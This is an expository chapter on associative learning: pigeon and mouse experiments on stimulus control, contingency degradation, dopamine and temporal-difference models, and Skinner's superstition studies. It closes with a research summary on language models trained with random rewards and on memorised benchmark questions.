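Pigeons may learn to tell colours apart in everyday life, before they enter a laboratory. *Chapter 7* describes Riley and Leuin's test of this idea, in which they raised birds in light of a single wavelength, 589 nanometres, which looks yellow. Ten days after hatching, the birds learned to peck a disc of that colour. A week later they pecked more at a disc of 569 nanometres than at one of 550, so the sloping gradient did not depend on having seen other colours. Kerr, Ostapoff and Rubel raised birds with a single sound and found flat gradients for pitch. The evidence on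 colour is mixed, however, because Peterson's ducklings, also raised in yellow light, produced rather flat gradients across a wider range of colours.

More training can also sharpen a cue's control over behaviour without any unrewarded stimulus. Hearst and Koresko rewarded pigeons for pecking a key marked with a vertical line, in 2 to 14 sessions of 50 minutes each. After 2 sessions, the birds pecked about 50 per cent more at a vertical line than at a horizontal one, and after 14 sessions they pecked more than three times as much at the vertical line as at the horizontal one.

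Pecking may account for part of the difference between sights and sounds. A peck that misses the key hits bare wall and earns nothing, so a bird trained with a line on the key also makes unrewarded pecks where the line is absent, though nobody planned this. A tone fills the whole box, so it is still playing when a stray peck goes unrewarded. Extra sessions could therefore teach a bird about the line but nothing about a constant tone.

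In that case, a lit key should compete strongly with a tone for control of pecking, and removing the light should give the tone more control. Van Houten and Rudolph (1972), in *The Development of Stimulus Control With and Without a Lighted Key*, had already studied how a lit key affects learning about a stream of air. In *Auditory stimulus control in pigeons* (1977), they tested a tone, as Jenkins and Harrison had. Their pigeons earned grain while the tone was on and had no unrewarded silent trials. Some pecked a lit key and others pecked in total darkness. The tone gained more control over pecking in the pigeons trained in the dark.

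A cue can therefore gain control without contrast trials. Jenkins and Harrison's flat gradient depended on what else the birds could see as well as on the lack of these trials. A trainer who omits them is relying on the cue being more noticeable than the other stimuli present, and may have little idea which stimuli a pigeon notices. Withholding reward during silence makes this knowledge less necessary, because it weakens the influence of whatever remains in the box when the tone stops.

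### Training on one feature, control by another

The steep gradient after training with silence is one of several cases in which animals became sensitive to a feature they did not need to use to earn rewards. Schwartz describes an experiment by Liu (1968), who conditioned rabbits to respond to a 1200 Hz tone, contrasted with a 2400 Hz tone for some rabbits and a light for others. The two groups' pitch gradients were statistically identical, and steeper than those of rabbits trained with only the tone and its absence, even though the light carried no information about pitch.

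Some experimenters have tested features that were the same on rewarded and unrewarded trials. Reinhold and Perkins (1955), for instance, trained animals to distinguish rough runways from smooth ones, with both leading to boxes of the same colour, then tested them with boxes of other colours. Dinsmoor concludes from research on stimulus control that generalisation gradients can steepen even when reward has not differed between values of the tested feature.

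Dinsmoor's explanation is that animals learn to observe. The conditions that increase a stimulus's control over behaviour also make animals look at it more often and for longer, and perhaps pay more attention to it. A pigeon that listens more closely because sound has become useful may also pick up the pitch.

Jenkins and Harrison's result may have a simpler explanation. The lit box was present with every test tone, so any pecking it caused would have raised the whole curve and made it look flatter. Withholding reward during silence would have removed that pecking and revealed a slope that was already there. This explanation fits Liu's rabbits less well, because the comparison group had also experienced the chamber without the tone and still had a shallower gradient.

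Attention is an ambiguous explanation in any case. vom Saal distinguishes at least five meanings of the word in research on animal learning. He cites an experiment in which Hearst (1962) trained monkeys to press a lever and pull a chain during the same sessions. When Hearst changed the brightness of the chamber, the monkeys changed how fast they pulled the chain but not how fast they pressed the lever. Asking whether these monkeys were attending to the light makes little sense without specifying the response.

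### When withholding reward is not enough

Withholding reward for one of two clearly different displays can fail to stop animals from responding to it. Staddon's *Stimulus Control and Performance* describes experiments in which Jenkins and Sainsbury showed pigeons two displays of small shapes that were alike except for one distinctive shape. Only pecks at one of the displays produced food. The birds easily learned to peck only the rewarded display when it contained the distinctive shape, but they kept pecking at both when the shape was on the unrewarded display.

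A distinctive shape gives a pigeon equally good information whether it marks the rewarded display or the unrewarded one, but pigeons tend to peck at the particular shape that signals food. If the distinctive shape marks the unrewarded display, the shapes that accompany food appear on both displays, and the bird keeps pecking at them. Pigeons can learn this harder version when the shapes are very close together, apparently because they then treat the display as a whole. A trainer teaching "act unless you see this" may therefore have more trouble than one teaching "act when you see this".

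A learner also needs a reason not to respond when reward is withheld. In an experiment by Hinson and Staddon, four rats earned food by pressing a lever during two alternating stimuli, until pressing during one of them stopped producing food. The rats pressed only a little less during that stimulus when they had nothing else to do, but when the box had a running wheel, they ran more and pressed much less. Staddon argues that rats with nothing else to do can tell the stimuli apart but lose almost nothing by pressing. The value learner described earlier is in much the same position.

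### Signals that tell people when to ask

Therapists face a similar problem when they teach people to make requests. Some children and adults with developmental disabilities hit or injure themselves because it brings attention or a favourite object. Functional communication training teaches them to ask with a word, gesture or card instead. At first the therapist grants every request, and the person may then ask constantly. Parents and teachers can't always respond, and if too many requests go unanswered, the person may stop asking and return to the old behaviour.

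Hanley, Iwata and Thompson (2001), in *Reinforcement schedule thinning following treatment with functional communication training*, tried several ways of granting fewer requests. With one participant, they kept lengthening the wait after each request, and the requests died out. Granting a request only after a fixed interval had passed led to an undesirably high rate of asking. The best results came from alternating periods when requests would succeed with periods when they would not, and signalling which was in effect. The participant then asked at a moderate, steady rate, even as the unrewarded periods grew longer.

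The researchers compared the same kind of alternation with and without signals in two other participants. Without a signal, a person can find out whether a request will succeed only by making it. Signals made it easier to lengthen the periods without reward. By the end of treatment, four-minute periods without reward alternated with one-minute periods in which requests were rewarded. The participants still made requests, mostly during the rewarded periods, and their problem behaviour stayed low or disappeared.

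In a later study, *Using multiple schedules during functional communication training to promote rapid transfer of treatment effects*, Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2015) first alternated periods when two children's requests were rewarded with periods when they were not, without signalling which was which. They then introduced signals in one setting after another, or with one therapist after another. Each time, the children soon made most of their requests in the rewarded periods, and problem behaviour remained close to zero. Because the signals were introduced at different times, general improvement with age or practice is an unlikely explanation. Both this study and the earlier one had too few participants to show how often the method would fail.

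Outside the clinic, adults rarely hold up a coloured card to show that they are free. In *Further examination of discriminated functional communication*, Leon, Hausman and colleagues (2010) used the adult's activity as the cue instead. They taught one child to say "excuse me" to get attention, and rewarded it when the adult was doing something easily interrupted, such as reading a magazine. In later tests with activities not used in training, the child asked mainly when the adult was not busy.

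## Free rewards when the cue is absent

Withholding reward when the cue is absent helps tie behaviour to the cue, and giving free rewards at those times can weaken that tie. Suppose a pigeon has learned that grain follows three tones in four and never comes during silence. The trainer then starts giving grain during silence too. Animals usually respond less to a cue after this kind of change, called contingency degradation, even though the pigeon would lose nothing by responding to the tone as before.

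Researchers disagree about why. On one view, free grain raises the bird's expectations during silence, so the tone no longer signals much improvement. On another, the bird learns when it eats, by registering what came before the grain, and with free grain it learns that the tone often didn't come first. Recent experiments with thirsty mice give each view some support.

### Announced and unannounced water

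The clearest comparison comes from the odour experiment by Qian and colleagues, which, as described earlier, showed that ΔP alone cannot explain how animals respond. The researchers trained 30 head-fixed mice in front of a water spout. On 40 per cent of trials, the mice smelled an odour for one second and, after a 2.5-second wait, received a drop of water three times in four. Another 20 per cent of trials had a different odour and no water, and the remaining 40 per cent were blank. Within five sessions, the mice were licking the spout in anticipation after the rewarded odour but not after the unrewarded one.

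For the next five sessions, the researchers changed only what happened on the blank trials.

| Group | Mice | Former blank trials | ΔP of the original odour | Licking after the original odour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 6 | still blank | 0.75 | unchanged |
| Degradation | 11 | water without warning, three times in four | 0.25 | fell |
| Cued reward | 12 | a new odour, then water three times in four | 0.25 | unchanged |

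The formerly blank trials made up two thirds of all trials without the original odour. Three quarters of them now included water, so the probability of water without the odour rose from 0 to 0.5.

The mice in the degradation group took longer to start licking after the odour, and more often failed to lick before the water came. They also licked more between trials. Reduced thirst seems unlikely to explain their weaker response to the odour. They drank twice as much per session as the conditioning group, but the cued-reward mice drank just as much and licked as eagerly as before. In all but the first degradation session, licking was also low in the early trials, before the mice could have quenched their thirst. When the researchers stopped the free water, the response to the odour recovered immediately, so the mice had evidently not forgotten what the odour meant.

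In 13 of the mice, the researchers also recorded the activity of nerve fibres that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain involved in learning about rewards. Many neuroscientists think that brief bursts of dopamine signal prediction errors. During the original training, the dopamine response to the odour grew while the response to the water shrank. Unannounced water then sharply reduced the response to the odour in eight mice, and announced water reduced it less in the other five. Dopamine matched licking only roughly, because the mice given announced water licked as much as before despite a somewhat weaker dopamine response.

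### The jump in expected reward

Temporal-difference models can explain this pattern by following expectations from moment to moment. Their prediction error is

δ = r + γV(next moment) − V(present moment)

Here r is any reward that arrives now. V is value, the total reward the animal expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, sets how much less.

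Just before the odour, the mouse expects a little water at some point. When the odour arrives, expected reward jumps. There is no water yet, so r is zero and the error is the size of the jump. During the delay, value climbs smoothly as the water gets closer, and a mouse that has learned the timing has almost no error. The error at the end of the delay is small and positive if the water comes, because the mouse expected it with a 75 per cent chance, and negative if it does not.

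The response to the odour therefore depends on two values, and free water changes only the value just before the odour. A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. In the simulations by Qian and colleagues, a future reward loses about a third of its value for each second of delay, so a 75 per cent chance of a drop in 3.5 seconds is worth about 0.19 of a drop now. The value just before the odour is the average value of the possible next trials, reduced for the uncertain wait until the next trial starts. The figures below assume that this wait reduces values to a quarter, and they ignore later trials.

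| Condition | Average value of the next trial | Value just before the odour | Value just after the odour | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Degradation | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Cued reward | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Unannounced water has the larger effect because it could arrive at the next instant, so a 75 per cent chance of a drop is worth 0.75. When the new odour appears, its water is still 3.5 seconds away and is worth only 0.19. The jump in value is largest in the conditioning group, slightly smaller in the cued-reward group and much smaller in the degradation group, the same order as the dopamine responses.

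ΔP and the temporal-difference error both subtract a baseline. For ΔP, the baseline is the average outcome over all trials without the cue. For the temporal-difference error, it is what the animal expects just before the cue appears, so the error can differ between two schedules with the same ΔP.

### A value for the time between trials

This explanation works only if the model gives a value to the time between trials. The simplest temporal-difference models represent only the period from cue to reward. In such a model, the value just before the odour is zero under every schedule, so the jump is always 0.19, with or without free water. Qian and colleagues compared several ways of representing the time between trials.

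One model assumed that mice time the interval perfectly, with a separate state for every fifth of a second since the last trial. It predicted a weaker response to the odour in both the degradation and cued-reward groups, because water arrived equally often and at the same times in both. It could not explain why cueing the water helped preserve the response to the odour.

A model with a single context state did better. This state is active throughout the session, like the box in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. It gains value from unannounced water, while most of the value from announced water goes to the new odour. The model predicted the right order of responses, but it matched their size only if mice discounted the future more steeply than earlier studies had found. With discounting that steep, the response to a cue should be only about a tenth of the response to unexpected water.

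The researchers prefer a belief-state model, which divides the interval into a "wait" state, when no trial can begin yet, and a "pre" state, when one could begin at any time. The mouse cannot observe which state it is in, so the model tracks the probability of each. As the interval goes on, "pre" becomes more likely and the expectation of water rises. The model fitted the dopamine responses using discount rates consistent with earlier measurements.

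The single-context and belief-state models make different predictions about licking after the unrewarded odour, which signals that the next trial is at least ten seconds away. In the single-context model, the value of the interval should not rise while nothing happens, whereas in the belief-state model it should drop and then climb. Mice in the degradation group stopped licking after this odour and then gradually resumed, licking more at seven to eight seconds than at 3.5 to five seconds (p = 0.04). The belief-state model also predicts a smaller dopamine response to the rewarded odour on trials when the mouse was already licking a lot. The degradation group showed a trend in this direction, but with only eight mice it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

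The researchers designed the belief-state model's two states with full knowledge of the task, which gave the model an unfair advantage. So they also trained small recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward over time. The networks received only the sequence of odours and water, and were trained to reduce the temporal-difference error. They reproduced the mice's dopamine responses without built-in states. The researchers could also recover the belief-state model's probabilities from the activity of the networks' units, more accurately in larger networks. Training with free water changed how the networks represented the time between trials, which took on a distinct pattern resembling the "wait" state. Free rewards can therefore change how this kind of learner represents the context, as well as the context's value.

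### Learning backwards from the reward

A rival theory starts from the reward. Adjusted net contingency for causal relations, or ANCCR, proposes that an animal that receives a reward looks back for cues that might have caused it. As *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* sets out, the model compares how strong the memory of a cue is at the moment of reward with how strong it is on average. A simplified version that counts trials is

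retrospective contingency = P(cue | reward) − P(cue)

During the original odour training, every drop of water followed the rewarded odour, which appeared on 40 per cent of trials, so this contingency was 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The extra water doubled the number of drops, so only half followed the odour and the contingency fell to 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. This was true whether or not another odour signalled the extra water.

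The full model makes further adjustments, including one for other cues that could explain the reward. Qian and colleagues still could not reproduce the difference between announced and unannounced water with any of the 21,000 combinations of settings they tried. They attribute this to the model's first step, which subtracts an average and so loses information about how expectations change between trials.

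Some of the researchers who developed ANCCR have since replied, in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), that mice may partly treat two odours that lead to the same water as one. To such a mouse, every drop in the cued-reward condition still follows an odour that means water, so only unannounced water weakens the association. As evidence, they note that the cued-reward mice learned unusually quickly to lick after the new odour. The recurrent networks lend this idea some support, because their activity was nearly identical after the new and original odours.

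The reply makes ANCCR fit the results by adding an assumption after those results were known. But Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that neither their theory nor its rivals naturally include this kind of generalisation, and they report new experiments that are harder to explain with the rival theories.

These experiments build on an old observation. When a cue stops bringing reward, animals stop responding to it, but they start again quickly once the rewards return. The mice in the odour experiment, for instance, resumed licking within ten trials after three sessions without water. ANCCR explains this by converting the backward association into a forward prediction using Bayes' rule:

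P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If rewards stop, P(reward) falls to zero and so does the prediction. But P(cue | reward) is updated only when a reward arrives, so the animal still remembers that the cue comes before rewards. It loses this memory only if it receives rewards that the cue did not precede.

Jeong and colleagues trained mice with two tones, A and B, each followed by sucrose half the time. They then stopped rewarding tone A, under different conditions for different groups. After a later period when neither tone brought sucrose, they restored the original schedule and measured how quickly the mice relearned.

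| Treatment of tone A | Relearning A | Relearning B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded, with no other trials | fast | fast |
| Unrewarded, mixed with rewarded trials of tone B | slow | fast |
| Unrewarded for five sessions, followed by sessions with only tone B and its rewards | slow | fast |
| Unrewarded for five sessions, followed by sessions of sucrose without any tone | slow | slow |

Mice that had experienced rewarded B trials mixed with unrewarded A trials relearned A no faster than they had learned it originally, and 40 per cent never relearned it. When the researchers suppressed dopamine activity just after the rewards on B trials, the mice relearned A quickly. Rewards that came without tone A therefore seem to have erased the memory, and the erasure required dopamine at the time of those rewards.

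The most informative group is the one that received only B trials after its A sessions had ended. According to some prediction-error theories, animals preserve an old memory by assigning the unrewarded trials to a separate, inferred situation. On this account, these mice should have stored A's old meaning, because they had already stopped responding to A by the time the B sessions began. But they still relearned it slowly. The type of recurrent network that had reproduced the odour results also failed to reproduce the difference between the groups in the top two rows.

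These experiments tested free rewards after a cue had stopped leading to reward, whereas in the degradation experiment water still followed the odour three times in four. That difference may explain why licking after the odour recovered as soon as the free water stopped. Free rewards appear to reduce responding temporarily when the cue still leads to reward, and more lastingly when it no longer does.

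### What the licking measures

The temporal-difference account does not explain why free water changed the mice's licking after the odour. In the calculation above, the value just after the odour is 0.19 in all three conditions, so if mice lick according to how much water they expect, their licking at that point should have been the same in all three.

In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) propose that the jump in value drives both learning and, through dopamine, licking directly. The four researchers, who had all worked on the odour experiment, reanalysed its data and found that mice licked more on trials when the odour produced a larger dopamine response. The correlation averaged 0.33 even on the last day of conditioning, when the mice knew the odour well. Data from four other studies showed a similar pattern.

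A correlation like this could have another cause. A mouse that smells the odour more clearly on one trial may both have a larger dopamine response and expect water more strongly, and changes in arousal could affect both dopamine and licking. Dopamine also peaked spontaneously between trials, when there was no odour. Licking increased just after these peaks during conditioning and degradation, but not reliably during the cued-reward phase, so dopamine's effect on licking may depend on what else the mouse expects.

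Suppressing dopamine on randomly chosen trials provides a better test. If licking depends only on learned value, mice should lick equally on suppressed and normal trials, because any change in what they have learned carries over to both. If dopamine drives licking directly, they should lick less on the suppressed trials. Hennig and colleagues found one earlier experiment of this kind, and the mice did lick less on those trials. However, a direct effect of dopamine does not explain every result, because the cued-reward group's dopamine response to the original odour fell but its licking did not.

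If this account is right, an animal that responds less to a cue after free rewards may still expect just as much from the cue as before. An observer who sees only the behaviour would wrongly conclude that the animal now expects less from it.

### The time between rewards

Free rewards also shorten the time between rewards, which may itself slow learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught mice that a brief tone signalled sucrose. The mice needed an average of 94 pairings to learn this when trials were about 60 seconds apart, but 8.8 when trials were about 600 seconds apart. The total training time was about the same, so nine tenths of the pairings on the faster schedule apparently added nothing. Learning per pairing rose in proportion to the gap between trials from 30 to 600 seconds, but with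 an hour between trials, mice learned less from each pairing than this relationship predicted.

The number of rewards the mice needed to learn depended on the time between rewards, not the time between tones. When the researchers kept 60 seconds between trials but rewarded only half the tones, doubling the time between rewards, the mice that learned needed just 45 rewards. However, they eventually licked less than half as much as mice that received sucrose after every tone.

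Burke and colleagues tested whether competition from the context explains this effect. Frequent rewards could give the chamber a high value, which long gaps without reward would then lower. The researchers gave some mice six closely spaced pairings a day and then left them in the chamber for about 55 minutes without rewards. These mice learned no faster than other mice with closely spaced pairings.

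ANCCR predicts that learning per reward should be proportional to the time between rewards. It updates its backward association only when a reward arrives, so each update needs more weight when rewards are rare. A standard temporal-difference model updates at every moment, which gives no similar reason to expect this proportionality. Burke and colleagues could not make such a model fit their data, although they came closer by adding the rule by hand. However, they tested a version that Qian and colleagues had already found unable to explain their own odour data, and did not try the belief-state model.

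In their experiment with free rewards, some mice received two deliveries of chocolate milk, without warning, between successive pairings of tone and sucrose. If all rewards had counted equally towards the time between rewards, these mice should have needed about 27 pairings to learn. They needed 12, compared with the 8.5 expected if only sucrose counted. Free sucrose should slow learning much more, but the researchers did not test this.

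By this rule, free sucrose would slow learning about a new cue even if a different signal preceded the sucrose, because the time between sucrose rewards would still be shorter. Signalling free rewards could then protect the animal's response to a cue it already knows without helping it learn a new one.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

The belief-state model and ANCCR, with its added assumption of generalisation, can both explain why announced water left licking unchanged, but they should make different predictions about variations on that experiment.

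| Change to the cued-reward schedule | Belief-state model | ANCCR with generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the extra water with a light instead of an odour | protection continues | protection weakens, because a light has less in common with an odour |
| Continue for many more sessions | protection continues | protection may fade as mice learn to tell the signals apart |
| Shorten the delay between the new odour and its water | dopamine response to the original odour falls further | no clear reason for a further fall |

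Qian and colleagues make the prediction about the shorter delay themselves. It follows from the calculation above, because the new odour would be worth more when it appeared, which would raise the value of the moments before any odour. The other predictions follow from the logic of each account. Nobody has yet reported these tests.

Suppressing dopamine on random trials tests whether dopamine affects responding directly. That could be true under either of these two accounts of learning, so the test would not decide between them.

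### Announcing the extra reward

A trainer cannot always avoid giving rewards when the cue is absent, but the odour experiment suggests that a separate signal can limit how much these rewards weaken the cue's effect. If the pigeon has to receive grain during silence, the trainer could switch on a lamp a few seconds beforehand. The bird could then keep expecting little grain from silence alone, and the tone would still signal that grain is more likely.

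If the belief-state model is correct, the lamp should come on before the grain drops. A lamp that comes on just as the grain drops gives almost no warning, so the bird would still have reason to expect grain at any moment. If ANCCR with generalisation is correct, the signal should resemble the original cue, but this is a drawback if the bird is supposed to treat the two differently. The evidence for either recommendation comes from mice that already knew the original odour well and received the announced water for only five sessions.

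Using a different kind of reward may also help, as the chocolate milk suggests. Qian and colleagues describe an experiment by Garr and colleagues in which one cue signalled sugar water and another food pellets. When free sugar water began to arrive, the dopamine response to the sugar-water cue fell below the response to the food cue. Both ANCCR and the belief-state model can reproduce this result, so the advice for a trainer would be the same under either.

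## Rewards that ignore what the learner does

The mice in the odour experiment received water whether or not they licked. Hungry pigeons that receive food regardless of what they do often develop odd, repetitive movements. For *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner kept eight birds at 75 per cent of their well-fed weight and used a clock to swing a food hopper into the cage for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds.

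Six of the birds developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and the sixth pecked towards the floor without touching it.

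The action's ΔP was zero, since food would have come just as often if the birds had stood still. Skinner argued that timing alone was enough to reinforce an action. Whatever a bird is doing when the hopper appears, it becomes more likely to do again, so the next feeding is more likely to come during the same action. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. Once a bird repeated its movement five or six times in 15 seconds, food always arrived within a few seconds of a repetition.

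Skinner's best evidence that the food reinforced behaviour by accident comes from a bird that hopped from its right foot to its left. When the food stopped, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped, and it resumed when the clock began delivering food again. Skinner then withheld the food until the hopping ceased. When the food returned, the bird began walking about the cage and did not go back to hopping.

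### What pigeons do when food is due

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure and recorded what each bird did in every second between feedings. Four pigeons received free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds. Each bird came to do various things just after eating, such as turning, flapping its wings or pecking the floor. As the next feeding approached, it settled on one activity and continued until the food came. On the 12-second schedule, all four birds settled on pecking at the wall that held the food hopper.

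Accidental pairing should strengthen whatever behaviour the food most often follows. In the first few sessions, three of the birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so food followed this behaviour more than any other. Yet they later dropped it abruptly and pecked instead. One bird had not pecked at all in its first seven sessions and switched in its eighth. Once a bird began to peck, it never changed to a different final activity, even over 140 sessions in one case.

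Food came regardless of what the birds did, but the time since the last feeding was still a useful cue. None of the irregular intervals ended between 13 and 21 seconds, and two birds pecked slightly less during part of this gap. When Staddon and Simmelhag also made food depend on pecking a key, the pattern of behaviour hardly changed. They suggest that this requirement mainly affected where the birds pecked.

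Pigeons peck at grain, so they may have begun to peck when grain was due, much as they peck a lit key that signals food even when pecking cancels the food. Staddon and Simmelhag doubt that this explains every case. One bird kept its head in the food opening throughout its first schedule, and the others pecked at the wall rather than the place where food appeared. Skinner's bird that hopped until the food came doesn't fit either. Accident may explain such individual habits, but not why birds with different early habits came to peck.

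### Free food for an action that already earns food

In 1980, Hammond applied contingency degradation to rats that could press a lever at any time. Hammond divided each session into one-second periods. If a rat pressed during a period, it received water with a fixed probability. When Hammond made water equally likely after a period without a press, the rats pressed much less.

Rats that receive free water may also press less because they are less thirsty, or because they spend more time drinking. A design with two levers and two foods controls for these possibilities. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, Halbout, Liu and Ostlund (2016) trained rats to press one lever for grain pellets and another for chocolate-flavoured pellets, in separate sessions. They then made one of the foods free in both sessions. For a rat whose free food was grain, the schedule was as follows.

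| Lever available | Second with a press | Second without a press |
|---|---|---|
| Grain lever | 1-in-20 chance of grain | 1-in-20 chance of grain |
| Chocolate lever | 1-in-20 chance of chocolate | 1-in-20 chance of grain |

A 20-minute session has 1,200 seconds, so the rat receives about 60 pellets with either lever, however much it presses. General fullness and time spent eating should therefore affect both levers alike. In experiments of this kind, rats usually come to press less on the lever whose food is free. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, this may be because the box itself comes to predict grain, but not chocolate, which weakens the grain lever's association with its food.

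A rat might still tire of grain in particular. Halbout and colleagues therefore also tested the rats in five-minute sessions with both levers and no food, so the rats were not filling up on grain while choosing.

In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave trained mice food at random times, about every 80 seconds, while pressing a lever produced none. Over eight days the mice pressed less but checked the food tray as often as before, so they had not lost interest in food. However, they might have pressed less even without the free food, because pressing no longer produced food.

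Rats with long training on one simple task tend to keep pressing a lever after degradation, when food no longer depends on pressing. They also tend to keep pressing when they have just eaten their fill of the food it earns. Psychologists call such behaviour habitual, as opposed to goal-directed. Training with several actions and foods usually keeps behaviour goal-directed, so the two-lever design tends to prevent the insensitivity that it could detect. Earlier studies had found that cocaine speeds up habit formation, but when Halbout and colleagues used this design, rats with a history of cocaine injections were more sensitive to degradation than untreated rats. The design's tendency to keep behaviour goal-directed may explain this result.

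### Random rewards for language models

If all actions earn the same reward on average, the average update of the policy-gradient learner described earlier is zero. Nothing then steadily weakens what the learner already does, and in this respect it resembles a rat with a habit. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards sharply raised some language models' scores on mathematics tests, even though by this reasoning they should teach a model nothing.

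Developers often train models on mathematics by having a program check each final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Shao and colleagues replaced this check with progressively worse ones. They trained ten models from the Qwen (Alibaba), Llama (Meta) and OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) families. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, from a starting score of 49.4 per cent.

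| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. Models responded differently to training because they started with different habits. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. It was right 61 per cent of the time with code and 28 per cent without. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 96 per cent.

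Code did not help every model. Without training them further, Shao and colleagues made several models begin each answer with a statement that they would use Python.

| Model | Answers with code beforehand | Usual score | Score when made to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 15.2% |

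Training that makes a common habit more common therefore helps only if the habit is good. OLMo2-7B-SFT already wrote code almost all the time, but it did better when it didn't.

Code accounts for only part of the gain. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had used code in 96 per cent of its answers, and had been as accurate as before both with and without code, its score would have risen to about 59 per cent. That rise is less than half the one random rewards produced. Other habits probably contributed, since rewarding the model only for not repeating itself also raised its score. When the researchers withheld reward from any answer containing code, rewards for format stopped helping, but rewards for wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before.

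### How a coin toss could favour a common answer

Shao and colleagues used a training method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and the program gives each one an advantage, a number that determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

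If four of the 16 answers win the coin toss, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each winner has an advantage of 1.73 and each loser has an advantage of −0.58. The 16 advantages add up to zero. If all the answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

The toss doesn't depend on what an answer says, so every answer has an average advantage of zero. Most of the model's answers were correct, so correct answers received most of the rewards, but they also received most of the penalties. Their larger share of the rewards therefore doesn't explain the result.

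Shao and colleagues instead proposed an explanation based on clipping, which limits how much the model can change while it learns from one batch of answers. For each token (a word or part of a word), the program divides the current probability by the probability when the model wrote the answer. Above a ratio of 1.2, a positive advantage no longer raises the token's probability, and below 0.8, a negative advantage no longer lowers it. Updates in the opposite direction still apply. With random rewards, the updates cancel on average between these limits, but beyond either limit the only remaining updates move the probability back toward its earlier value.

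| Original probability | Pushed up below | Pushed down above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02, which is impossible |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit, so clipping never pushes it down, while a rare token soon reaches its limit. Shao and colleagues concluded that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to write.

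However, looking at one token at a time exaggerates this difference. Suppose the common token has a single alternative, which starts at 0.15 and has limits of 0.12 and 0.18. If the common token rises above 0.88, its alternative falls below 0.12, and the push that raises the alternative brings the common token back down. If the common token falls below 0.82, a similar push brings it back up. Clipping here resists movement in both directions, and it favours the common token only after that token drops below 0.68.

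The experimental results also conflict. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards produced no gain on average, although individual runs varied widely and some did well. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with closely matched settings and found that scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that the ordinary updates were at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, which affected no more than 0.2 per cent of tokens. But the ordinary updates cancel on average under random rewards, so the much smaller correction could still matter if it always pushed in the same direction. The gains without clipping are better evidence that clipping is not necessary.

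Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. They measure damage as the help that correct rewards would have given to correct answers, minus the help that random rewards gave. The average damage on their scale is 4 when eight of 16 answers are correct, and 1.75 when 14 are. But in both cases this equals all the help that correct rewards would have given, so random rewards give correct answers no help on average. The calculation can explain why stronger models have steadier scores, but not why the scores rise.

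### Memorised questions and low starting scores

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the gains on MATH-500 and then checked whether Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a test that appeared after Qwen's release, neither model completed any problem exactly.

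Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Accurate rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. This is good evidence that the large gains depend on familiar material, but these problems also require a different kind of reasoning from MATH-500.

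Two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition with 30 questions in each set, allow a closer comparison. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 questions by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. Shao and colleagues found that the gains from random and wrong rewards largely vanished on the 2025 questions, which appeared after the model's training data ended.

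A model can memorise problems without simply reciting stored answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still solved familiar problems when the researchers changed the numbers, but it stopped writing code when they retold the same problems as a different story. The familiar wording evidently helped to trigger the habit of writing code.

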